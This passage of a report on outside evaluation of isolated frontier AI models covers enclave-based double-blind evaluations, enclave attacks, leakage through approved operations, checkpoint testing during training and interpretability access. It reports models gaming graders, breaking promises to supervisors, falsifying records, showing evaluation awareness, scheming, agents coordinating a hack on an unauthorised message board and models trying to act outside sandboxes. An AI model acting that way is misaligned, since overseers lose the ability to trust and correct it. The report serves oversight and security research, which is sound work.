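### Why evaluators keep their questions secret

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define a privacy problem as one where an evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to keep from it. The problem is *mutual* if the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep from it. For example, an evaluator may need to examine weights that the developer won't show, while the developer wants to screen test questions that the evaluator won't show. Bucknall et al. found that methods for outside testing rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

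Evaluators have several reasons to keep their tests secret. One is that the questions could end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. A developer could also train a model to underperform, or to behave safely, only on the tests it will face, a possibility raised in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (a 2025 design for secure AI chips). Questions about hacking or weapons may be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluators may want to hide how they score answers, because a developer that knows the scoring method can tailor its model to it.

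Evaluators usually rely on contracts and promises not to log the questions, which work as long as the developer keeps its word and makes no mistakes. Evaluators can also write new questions for every model, but this is expensive and makes comparisons unreliable, since a drop in dangerous answers from one model to the next might only mean that the new questions were easier.

### A test from start to finish

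A hardware enclave's guarantees start at the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes, and each side compares them with the hashes of the software it expects. Each side also sends a random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

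A matching hash shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. To learn that, someone has to read the public source code, build the program from it and get a file with the same hash. Programmers call this a reproducible build. Even one honest person who gets a different file can expose a substitution.

Trask and colleagues set out the following procedure for a test in which both sides have something to hide:

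| Step | What happens | What the developer sees | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Each side may share a fake version of its model or test, so that the other can write code to fit | The fake test | The fake model |
| Launch | One side starts the enclave and pays for it; its only special power is to switch it off | Which software should be running | The same |
| Attestation | The chip signs the hashes of the software | The signed report | The signed report |
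| Upload | Both sides send in code, and their weights or questions, over encrypted connections | The evaluator's code, minus any redactions | The developer's code, minus any redactions |
| Approval | Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both agree | Whether the evaluator approves | Whether the developer approves |
| Test | The model answers the questions in encrypted memory | Nothing | Nothing |
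| Release | The enclave sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed on, then shuts down | Only what they agreed | Only what they agreed |

The order can vary. In an earlier trial, the two sides sent the weights and questions only after both had approved the code. That is safer, because a party that dislikes the code can withdraw before sending anything valuable.

Parts of the code are redacted because code can contain trade secrets too. Even secret code consists of small, standard operations, such as adding two blocks of numbers, so Trask and colleagues have the enclave check that the redacted parts use only operations from an approved list. They reason that the hidden code can't send data over a network, because none of the approved operations can.

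### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, first tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe this deliberately small test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's secret questions. The test ran on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor protecting the rest of the machine.

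The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Agreeing on the computation took nearly all of that time, while moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, a 2025 account of the same trial, says only that the evaluation took under two hours. The trial showed that two organisations could jointly approve and run a test, but it couldn't show that either would trust the system with real secrets. The researcher running the test could also see the model's full design.

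Google DeepMind then tried it with a real product. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the trial on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and Trask and colleagues give the details in a technical report. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ran in Google's cloud on one H100 chip, with an Intel processor encrypting the main memory.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first evaluation, using questions from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety test made by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before. They were meant to draw out harmful answers on subjects including chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore's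 context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither institute could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

The technical report shows that outsiders can query a closed model when both sides have real secrets to protect. It gives no scores, so it doesn't tell readers how safe Gemini is.

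It also acknowledges several gaps. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code and the approved list couldn't cover it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation report.

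This last gap is the most serious. Normally the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's protection. In this trial, Google was the cloud provider, but it also owned the model, wasn't supposed to see the questions, and vouched for the check. The setup still protected AVERI better than a contract would have, because it made the questions much less likely to end up in Google's logs by accident. It would offer weaker protection against a company determined to read them.

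Neither trial used air-gapped machines, and both were limited to asking a model questions and collecting its answers. A larger model would need many chips, and the timing of traffic between them could reveal details of the model's design. The 2024 team listed this problem for further research.

### The glass-box proposal

Evaluators need more than a question-and-answer channel to study a model's internals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, describes a "glass-box" system that would let them do this without holding the model's weights. Its three layers are a hardware enclave that holds the model, an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that offers a standard set of measurements evaluators can request, and a governed exit that limits what they can take away, so that nobody can rebuild the model from the results. The proposal includes three ways to deploy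 the system, which place trust in different parties.

For example, an evaluator could use the interface to run a detector on a model's activations for 10,000 transcripts. The exit would release the detector's scores but not the activations.

The enclave layer already exists, and the proposal calls it "production-ready". The instrumentation layer is a detailed design that still needs building and testing. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried a similar design. Its version would let evaluators record activations, steer the model, see which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each word, and compute gradients. Pour Demain ran vllm-lens, an interpretability tool from the UK AI Security Institute, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, inside an enclave of eight NVIDIA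 H200 chips. It also demonstrated controls on access and outgoing data.

The enclave's protection slowed GLM-5.1 by about 33% with the tool attached, compared with 7% in ordinary use. The tool has to copy out activations at every layer, so the chip can't replay a recorded sequence of instructions as it usually does. Instead, the main processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions for each token, each over an encrypted link.

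The 33% figure compares the tool with and without protection, so it leaves out the time the tool itself adds. In another set of timings, a job that took 0.445 seconds on an unprotected machine without the tool took 2.168 seconds with both the protection and the tool. At that rate, a day's work would take almost five days. Most of the delay would also occur on an unprotected machine, and the tool's designers could reduce it by keeping the shortcut for layers that nobody is studying.

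McCann-Sayles and Verma work with the company that supplied the enclave, so they have an interest in a good result. The test shows that the hardware can run this kind of analysis on a very large model, but not that the exit controls would stop a skilled thief. No developer has reported opening a closed frontier model to outsiders in this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same "implementation gap" between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

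### How an enclave test can fail

Someone with physical access to a machine can defeat its hardware enclave. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that works on the latest enclaves from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker has to put a small device between a memory chip and its slot, which takes about three minutes, and take over the core of the operating system. Intel (2025) explains that the device reads encrypted data as it passes. For data with few possible values, the attacker can then build a dictionary that matches each encrypted value to the original.

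According to SecurityWeek, the attack also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's chips, so a signed report from a tampered machine may be worthless. Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to stop physical attacks. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lists this as a shortfall and would require tamper-resistant chips.

Locked rooms and guards keep outside thieves away from the memory slots, but the developer can enter the room. On an isolated site, the evaluator's questions are therefore much less secure than the developer's weights. The two sides could inspect the machine together, put numbered seals on the case and leave a camera running. Even so, an evaluator whose questions would be dangerous for the developer to have should probably not rely on a hardware enclave that the developer controls.

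Approved operations can also leak secrets when combined. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current chips have no mechanism to stop this, and the approved list in Trask and colleagues' procedure has the same weakness. The list can keep hidden code off the network, but that code could still write secrets into the results that leave the enclave. A score reported to 15 decimal places can carry about 50 bits of stolen data, while one rounded to a whole percentage can carry fewer than 7. Rounding is easy for a single score, but it won't work for a full transcript or stop someone who asks thousands of slightly different questions about a model's activations and pieces the answers together. The enclave needs a running total of how much data each evaluator has taken out, and a person should review the results before they leave.

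When a model gives a strange answer in an ordinary chat, an evaluator can ask about it at once, but in an enclave that runs only approved code, the follow-up may need a new approval. At the 2024 trial's pace, 20 follow-ups would take more than nine hours of both sides' time.

Much of this delay is avoidable because prompts count as data, not code. The two sides could approve one program that accepts any prompt, and the evaluator could then improvise prompts at a terminal beside the machines. They could also put an AI investigator in the enclave to ask the follow-up questions and send out only its findings. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a prototype that uses a language model as a go-between in this way, running on an H100 chip and monitored by a second model from a different company. The prototype handles private text and hasn't been used to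 test a model's safety. The *AuditBench* experiments also showed that AI investigators miss a lot.

The evaluator may also be testing the wrong model. Bucknall and colleagues note that the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one that earns the most money, so a developer has a reason to swap them. The enclave makes a swap harder to spot because the evaluator isn't allowed to look at the weights. Including a hash of the loaded file in the signed report wouldn't rule out a swap, because linking that file to a particular training run requires separate proof.

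### Checking attestation without a connection

Verifying an attestation normally uses the internet. The verifier needs the chip maker's certificates, the correct hashes for genuine chip software, and a current list of certificates the maker has withdrawn. Intel's instructions for machines with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA chip rely on two online services, one from each company. NVIDIA's service compares the chip's report with what Intel calls "golden measurements".

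NVIDIA also has a local verifier, which does the comparison on the customer's own machine. But NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the verifier still fetches the correct hashes and the withdrawal data from NVIDIA's cloud, so the check fails on an air-gapped network. For such networks, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of both on site. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

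An isolated site's stored copy of the list of revoked certificates goes out of date. If someone steals a chip's signing key and NVIDIA revokes its certificate, the site will keep accepting the key until someone carries in the new list. A dishonest developer could deliberately delay the update. The access agreement should set a maximum age for the list, perhaps a week, and let evaluators bring their own copy to compare.

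Evaluators could verify the signed report on their own computer, so that they don't have to rely on the developer's verifier. They would give the machine a random number, then carry the report out on a disk after a security check. In Trask and colleagues' design, the report also contains a public key that the enclave creates when it starts. Evaluators could encrypt their questions with that key and send them in, and only that enclave could read them. The machine would have to stay on in the meantime, because restarting it would create a new key. None of this needs a network connection, but nobody has reported trying it with an AI model.

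The SL5 draft requires software and human reviewers to screen all incoming data, which they can't do for questions they can't read. A developer could run the screening program inside the hardware enclave and release only whether the questions passed, but then no human would review them. The developer could also waive the rule for the evaluation enclave, for the same reasons that it might allow unsigned code there.

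## Testing checkpoints while an isolated training run is under way

An evaluation enclave holds one checkpoint, and the developer may keep training the model while evaluators test it. Outside evaluators have usually worked on the final checkpoint. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, it had API access to the final checkpoint, along with the raw chain of thought and a version without safeguards. Testing the final checkpoint works well for a product, because customers get roughly the model that evaluators examined, but it works badly for an isolated model, because the developer may use unfinished versions internally and may never release the final one.

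### Why the finished model is not enough

Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may come from internal use, long before release. A misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend) might start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor's training. The main example is the Hugging Face incident, which happened too early in development for a test of the final checkpoint to catch.

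An earlier test might have missed the problem too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack over several days. A test that gives one agent one task for an hour probably wouldn't have produced this behaviour at any checkpoint. The argument also fits Anthropic's incidents less well, because those happened during outside testing.

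Another reason to test early is that warning signs may disappear. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developers. To escape detection, a schemer must choose its moments well, and its reasoning must be too obscure for anyone to work out what it would do in other circumstances. Partway through training, it might still choose its moments badly or write out its reasoning plainly. Apollo Research is very uncertain that scheming would develop this way, and concedes that it might be undetectable at every stage.

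Developers already monitor their own training runs, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this among the company's methods. But Apollo Research says that internal teams are rushed and mainly look for faults that hurt the product, which a model that hides its scheming well might not have.

### Evaluation awareness during o3's training

The best-documented case is OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a part of its reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever scored well.

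Researchers gave successive checkpoints a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The share of episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% at first to 20.6% by the end, although this training had included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model hadn't simply learned to mention alignment tests everywhere.

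A broader kind of reasoning, about how someone might be grading or monitoring the model, increased on both kinds of test. In one test, this reasoning became more common while the total length stayed about the same, so longer answers don't explain the increase. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report similar increases in more recent training runs.

The change between this stage and release varied by test. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of episodes to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, such reasoning hardly changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that gives the model a reason to underperform, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

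An evaluator with only the released model would have seen almost no falsified records and little sign of a problem. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its real reasoning. The earlier checkpoint doesn't settle that question, but seeing it would have given an evaluator a reason to investigate.

A model's behaviour can also change direction more than once during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews work on public checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model. The model hardly ever mentioned being tested during its initial training on text. It mentioned this much more often after training on example answers, less often after training on which of two answers people prefer, and more often again after reinforcement learning. Someone who tested it only after the preference training would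 have missed both rises.

A model that never mentions tests may still be a problem. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) examined checkpoints of a model that researchers had trained as a test case for scheming. A judge found written evaluation awareness in 0–1% of its episodes, compared with 6–23% for the original model and a control. Searching for obvious phrases can also miss a model's references to oversight. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was overseeing it, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed this only after extensive reading by hand.

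### Reward-seeking across checkpoints

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested four checkpoints from the same o3 run for reward-seeking, or doing whatever the model believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to spot because a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model act alike as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

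The researchers therefore set the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership by training two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

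| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 episodes, so chance doesn't explain the wider gap. A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any invented documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. The 9% figure is more revealing because it suggests that the model would keep its word if it thought honesty was being graded.

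Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained the change. They had also tried the method on three models trained to please a known party. It worked well for the two trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because its training hadn't fully worked.

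On an isolated site, this experiment would need much more than a question-and-answer channel. For a related set of tests on coding style, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, drawing on about 110,000 invented documents. The SL5 draft's screening would probably flag these documents, since they are meant to give a model false beliefs. Evaluators could instead have a model already on the site write the documents, so that only the instructions would need screening.

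### From a saved checkpoint to a decision

No one has published a full procedure for testing checkpoints behind an air gap, but existing proposals supply most of the steps.

Before the run starts, the developer and the outside evaluators should agree when tests will happen, so that the developer can't offer only checkpoints that make the model look good. The evaluators might test after every tenth of the planned training and whenever staff are about to start using a new checkpoint. Certain events should trigger extra tests. UK AISI suggests testing when a model passes the previous best model on general benchmarks during training, and a sudden rise in monitoring alerts would also be a sensible trigger. But a developer that knows the date of a test could adjust the model beforehand to do better on it, so evaluators should also be able to pick a few checkpoints without notice. Charnock and colleagues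 list unannounced assessments among their options.

At each test point, the developer saves a checkpoint, as it already does to recover from crashes. Staff then carry a copy on an encrypted drive to evaluation machines inside the site's boundary. Copying a 1-terabyte checkpoint at 1 gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, so approvals will probably take longer than the transfer. The developer should keep every tested checkpoint until the evaluators have published their report, in case they need to retest one.

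Evaluators can give the developer a fixed set of tests to run and get the transcripts back, or they can question the checkpoint themselves and follow up on anything odd. Apollo Research considers the second method strictly more useful, but thinks developers should try the first right away. Developer-run tests are especially convenient on an isolated site, because the developer can screen and sign them once and run them on every checkpoint without escorting anyone. But the developer sees the questions, so evaluators should keep some back for their own visits.

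Evaluators then compare the results with those from earlier checkpoints, using the same questions and settings. This comparison could reveal a change like the one OpenAI describes. Its previous models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, while a new model built for long tasks often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. The machines that run these tests therefore need containment at least as strong as that of the training machines.

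Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the evaluators' findings, with serious or unresolved concerns going to the board or another oversight body. During a live run, that employee also needs the authority to pause training within hours. The evaluators and the developer should agree in advance which results would lead to a pause, because pausing is expensive and managers will be tempted to explain a bad result away.

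Apollo Research doesn't expect these tests to delay releases, since the tests run alongside training. They still take up chips and staff that the developer could use for other work.

### Half-trained models and old results

A half-trained model can be hard to test because it may not yet follow instructions, use tools correctly or give answers in the expected format. If it fails a hacking exercise, it may lack hacking skill, or it may just be unable to use the command line. Evaluators can give the checkpoint a little extra training in these basics, but they are then testing a slightly different model. They should give every checkpoint the same extra training so that comparisons are fair.

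Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret partway through training. The o3 checkpoint that falsified records in 95.2% of episodes hadn't yet had its safety training, so a high rate at that stage isn't necessarily a reason to abandon a run, though it is a strong reason to keep the checkpoint away from real work.

If the rate later falls, evaluators need to know what the developer did in between. Apollo Research proposes a "process review", in which the developer records what it noticed during training and how it responded. Apollo Research thinks these records would be much easier to share than training data. For example, staff might see alarming reasoning and train the model on nicer-looking examples. Doing this once may be reasonable, but after many rounds it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasoning, and nobody yet knows how much is too much.

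Results also go out of date. In a 100-day run, evaluators might take a checkpoint on day 40, test it for ten days and report on day 50. By then the checkpoint would be a tenth of the run behind the current model. If they then started again with a new checkpoint, their latest report would always describe a model between 10 and 20 days old. A behaviour that first appeared on day 41 would go unreported until day 60.

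Evaluators can shorten this delay by running a one-day automated screen every few days and saving the ten-day test for a few important points in the training run. The agreement could also bar staff from giving a checkpoint broad permissions until it has passed the screen.

### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 episodes on average. The chance of not seeing it is 99.9% in a single episode and about 5% in 3,000 episodes (0.999^3,000). Evaluators therefore need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

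It takes many more episodes to tell whether a rare behaviour is becoming more common. The table assumes that an episode averages 50,000 tokens and one server with eight AI chips generates 5,000 tokens a second by running many episodes at once. It leaves out time spent waiting for tools.

| Question | Episodes | Chance of detecting it | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a behaviour risen from 2% to about 20%? | 50 from each of two checkpoints | about 80% | 17 minutes |
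| Does a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 occur at all? | 3,000 | 95% | about 8 hours |
| Has a behaviour doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000? | 23,500 from each of two checkpoints | about 80% | about 5½ days |

Evaluators would have needed less than an hour to detect a change as large as the one in o3's evaluation awareness. Testing for 20 rare behaviours, with 3,000 episodes each, would take one server a week or ten servers about 17 hours. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the main reason a test takes ten days.

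People's time is a tighter limit. Nobody can read 3,000 transcripts of 50,000 tokens each, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. If it wrongly flagged 2% of them and each false alarm took half an hour to check, a single test would need 30 hours of reading.

If 3,000 episodes contain no dangerous behaviour, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but a company running a million episodes a day internally could still have hundreds of dangerous ones daily. Sampling is even less useful for events like the Hugging Face hack, because evaluators won't repeat a multi-day trial with many agents 3,000 times. They have to rely on a few realistic trials and on records of what the agents actually did.

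### Checking that it is the right checkpoint

Testing a checkpoint is wasted effort if the developer supplies the wrong one, whether by mistake or on purpose. A substitute might come from another run, or from the right run with some extra safety training that the working model never received. Matching hashes don't rule this out, because they can't show which training run produced a file.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, outlines a system that could help. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and designed the system for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. It is a working draft that nobody has tried, but its main ideas could be adapted to one developer's training run:

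1. During training, the developer records a hash of each checkpoint and of the training data used since the last one, and gives the signed hashes to the evaluator. Hashes don't reveal the weights, and each is only a few dozen bytes long, so the cap on outbound data is no obstacle.
2. Later, the evaluator picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random. The developer can't prepare only those intervals, because it has already committed to all the hashes.
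3. In an air-gapped room, machines load the earlier checkpoint and the logged data, repeat the training steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
4. The evaluator learns whether the two match, but doesn't receive the weights or the data.

If the developer saved a checkpoint every hour, a 100-day run would have 2,400 intervals. Re-running 24 of them would take about 1% of the whole run's computing power. If the developer had faked a tenth of the intervals, this check would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one fake.

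If the developer had faked only the interval leading to the tested checkpoint, a random check would have just a 1% chance of catching this. Evaluators should therefore always re-run the intervals immediately before and after the tested checkpoint, and choose the others at random. Re-running the later interval helps show that the developer continued training from that checkpoint and didn't prepare it only for the test. A developer determined to cheat could keep a decoy run going alongside the real one, but it would have to pay for both, and records of chip use might reveal the extra work.

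An honest developer can also fail the check. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so repeating the same training can give slightly different weights. Cankaya adds that a cosmic ray can flip a bit and that the checking software can make mistakes. The two sides should run trials to learn how large these innocent differences are, and set a tolerance. A tolerance that is too strict will lead to constant false accusations, while one that is too loose will let a cheat blame every mismatch on a malfunction. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on a series of investigations, with more disclosure at each step, until they find the cause of a mismatch.

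Reinforcement learning allows a first check that takes less compute. The developer can log the text the model produces during training and the probability it gives each token. Evaluators can then run some of that text through the checkpoint and see whether it gives nearly the same probabilities. This would quickly expose a model from the wrong run, although it might miss one that the developer had changed only slightly. For a voluntary assessment, hashes, this check and a few re-runs are probably enough. The guards and network sensors in Cankaya's full design make more sense for verification between hostile states.

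### METR's planned assessment of an OpenAI run

The closest real plan is among the pilots OpenAI announced in November 2026. According to OpenAI's text, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in "our largest reinforcement learning run to date", including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will be able to sample the run's checkpoints, records of episodes from training and testing, and OpenAI's misalignment monitoring records. Within agreed limits, it will set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI also intends to have METR test the monitors separately.

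Testing checkpoints during training would go well beyond METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. There, METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, but it couldn't tell from the final checkpoint when the cheating began. With a series of checkpoints, METR could find out when such behaviour became common, and it could check the training records to see whether the grader was rewarding it.

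Apollo Research considers such records more important than tests of the checkpoints. A model that schemes in an artificial test may do so for reasons unrelated to its training, but if it schemed on its actual training tasks and scored well, the training was rewarding it for scheming. The records also make rare behaviour easier to find, because evaluators can search existing episodes instead of generating thousands of new ones.

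OpenAI's description leaves open whether METR will work during the training run. If training has already ended, METR can still trace how the model changed, but its findings will come too late to pause the run. The plan covers only one run, so the work can't show whether other runs had the same problems.

Apollo Research suggests developing the methods on an older run, because leaked information about it would do less harm. An isolated developer could also start with a finished run. The developer and evaluators could practise copying checkpoints, re-running intervals and searching the records while nobody was waiting for a decision. They would then know how long each step takes before agreeing on test points for a live run.

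## Interpretability and academic research on an isolated model

Tests of successive checkpoints can show that a model's behaviour changed during training, but not what changed inside it. Interpretability researchers look for the internal cause. They need the model's activations, so at an SL5 site they would have to run their experiments inside the weight enclave.

In a typical study, a researcher records the model's activations while it reads a set of texts, then trains a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some property of each text from the activations alone. If a probe can tell true statements from false ones, the activations contain information about truth. The model may not use that information, so the researcher also changes the activations and observes the output. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example from Llama-3.1-8B,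 a model anyone can download. Increasing the activations of three of its neurons, the individual units inside the model, made it complete "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

Researchers often use activation patching to find which parts of a model cause a behaviour. They run the model on two inputs, copy the activations at one point from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. They repeat this at other points to find which ones affect the answer.

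Researchers can rarely plan all of their interpretability work in advance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire described part of the work as tinkering with models in a "relatively hypothesis-free way" to see how they behave.

### One small study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an isolated model internally separates true statements from false ones, as a first step towards a lie detector. The study might go like this:

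| Round | What the researcher does | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records activations for 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements and trains a probe on each layer | Code |
| 2 | Notices that more of the false statements contain "not", so the probe may have learned negation; rewrites the statements | Data |
| 3 | Tries the probe on new subjects, and its accuracy falls | Data |
| 4 | Reads the activations at the last word instead of the full stop, and accuracy recovers | A setting |
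| 5 | Pushes the activations towards "true" to see whether the model starts accepting false statements | Code |
| 6 | Gets garbled text, so tries a gentler push on fewer layers | A setting |
| 7 | Copies activations from true statements into false ones, layer by layer, to find the layers that matter | Code |

The computing takes little time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on 32 sentences with Llama-3.1-8B in about a third of a second. A researcher with a notebook could probably finish all seven rounds in a day.

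The SL5 draft bans notebooks inside a weight enclave, where every code change needs testing and a signature. If the settings are written into the program, five of the seven rounds require code changes. At two working days per approval, the researcher would wait ten working days in total.

The ban makes sense because a notebook runs whatever its user types, including a command to copy the weights. Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a large model in this way. An attacker who took over a researcher's session could also run any code they wanted.

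### Developing on an open model first

Researchers can avoid most of the waiting by writing and debugging their code on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and then submitting a finished program to the isolated site. The program should take the layer, the word position, the strength of the push and the statements as inputs, so that researchers can change them without changing the code. If they also include the operations for rounds 5 and 7, one approval covers the whole study and the wait falls to two days, plus two more for each operation they forgot to include.

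The program also has to work with a model that the researcher has never seen. The developer would need to reveal some of the design, such as the number of layers and the names of the parts, or have its own staff adapt the code.

Large jobs suit this arrangement better than small ones. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. This took about six hours on ten machines with eight AI chips each. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers could turn features up or down to steer the model's chain of thought as the model wrote it.

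On an isolated site, waiting two days for approval would be a modest delay for an overnight job that needs no supervision. The activations filled about 33 terabytes even when compressed, so researchers would have to train the autoencoder inside the enclave too. Goodfire also modified the software that runs the model, and a developer would want to examine such a change carefully. The harder part would be looking through the features afterwards and deciding what to try next.

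### Sending in experiments

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, already runs outsiders' experiments on large models that it hosts. Researchers write their code with a tool called NNsight, which turns the experiment into a graph that lists which internal values to read, what to calculate from them and where to put any changed values back. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. NDIF's servers carry out the listed steps while the model runs and return only the values the researcher marked for saving. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart.

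The model is already loaded, so users don't have to wait for it to start. For models with about 3 billion weights or more, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found in tests that this made remote experiments faster than loading and running the model on a dedicated machine.

NDIF hosts only open-weight models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could use the same design while keeping their weights secret. An air gap would cut the connection, but staff could carry the text file in and the results out. A file that lists known operations is also easier to check than ordinary code.

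A developer would still have to change a good deal. NNsight supports 217 basic operations, enough to express almost any experiment, and an attacker could combine them to leak data. Researchers also start by downloading a copy of the model that shows its structure without the weights, and a company may consider that structure a trade secret. NDIF's safeguards mainly keep users from interfering with one another's work. They weren't built to stop a state from stealing weights, since anyone can download the models NDIF hosts.

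It is also unclear whether the SL5 draft would allow such a service. A developer could sign the program that reads the lists and treat each list as data, which needs no signature. But a service that accepts any list and answers in seconds would work much like a notebook, so a security officer could reasonably say the ban covers it.

A fixed menu of operations is easier to defend. The developer might approve four: recording activations, training a probe, pushing activations in a chosen direction, and copying activations between runs. The researcher could then finish the small study in a day or two without further approval. The glass-box proposal's standard set of measurements is one such menu.

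The menu of operations would not be enough for a researcher whose question its designers hadn't foreseen. For example, someone who suspected that the model spreads information about whether a statement is true over several words might need a probe that reads them all together. Outside researchers should therefore help choose the operations, and the developer should promise to decide on requests for new ones within a set time.

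### A smaller or older model outside the enclave

The strictest rules protect what Thiergart and colleagues call "covered models", those above an ability threshold that the developer sets. An older or smaller model might fall below the threshold, and the developer could then put it on the wider isolated network, where the rules on code are looser. A researcher could do the small study there in a day, though still in a guarded room and probably with an escort.

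The result would apply only to the older model. That model may share much of its design with the newer one, which makes it a better place to develop tools than an unrelated open model. But *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's internal state can change abruptly even when the only difference is more training data from similar sources, so the researcher would still need to run the finished program on the covered model.

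### Goodfire at OpenAI

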